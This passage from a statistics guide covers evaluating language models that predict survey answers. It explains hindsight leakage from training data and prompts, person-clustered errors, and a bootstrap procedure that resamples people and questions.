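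Publication dates don't prevent every kind of hindsight. A model's training data may include a news report that turnout was 66%. This would improve the model's base rate for the question, and so its pooled score, but couldn't raise its AUC within the question. A published breakdown of turnout by age could improve both. Prompts can also leak information. Those in *HouseholdBench* include economic statistics as revised up to July 2026, which households and forecasters didn't have at the time. The revisions probably matter little for predicting whether one renter will buy a home.

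### Errors clustered by person

Many studies collect dozens of answers from each person and treat every answer as independent evidence. But if a model is wrong about someone's politics, it is likely to get several of that person's answers wrong. The usual standard error formula doesn't account for this, so the result looks more certain than it is.

Suppose a study has 200 people who answer 50 questions each, and a model's log loss is 0.015 lower than the baseline's, averaged over the 10,000 answers. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, the usual standard error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, and the improvement is three standard errors from zero. With m answers per person and a correlation of ρ between the differences for the same person, the true variance is larger by a factor of

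1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes this factor 5.9. The standard error is then 0.012, and an improvement of 0.015 could easily be chance.

A tester doesn't need to know ρ, because resampling whole people takes it into account. The method is a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data:

1. For every answer, compute the model's log loss minus the baseline's.
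2. Draw 200 people at random from the 200 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Each time a person appears, include all 50 of that person's answers.
4. Recompute the average difference, along with any base rates that came from the test data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

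If the confidence interval for the difference between the model's score and the baseline's includes zero, the study hasn't shown that the model beats the baseline. The same procedure works for AUC within each question, R² and F1. If several members of a household took part, the tester should draw households instead of people.

Ahn and colleagues resampled by person in this way and recalculated the average answers each time. The interval for their retest correlation of 0.612 runs from 0.602 to 0.623. Huang and colleagues resampled single cases as if they were independent. Each task has at most 200 cases, drawn from large surveys, so few households probably appear twice in the same task and the intervals may be roughly right. But people interviewed in the same quarter face the same economy, which could also make the errors in their forecasts similar.

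Resampling people shows how much the result might change with other people, but not with other questions. In the election survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism. With more than 4,000 people, an interval around the overall 10.8% would be narrow, yet the result for a fifth question could fall almost anywhere between 0.05% and 21%. To generalize to new behaviours, a study needs to include many behaviours, and the tester should resample the questions as well as the people.
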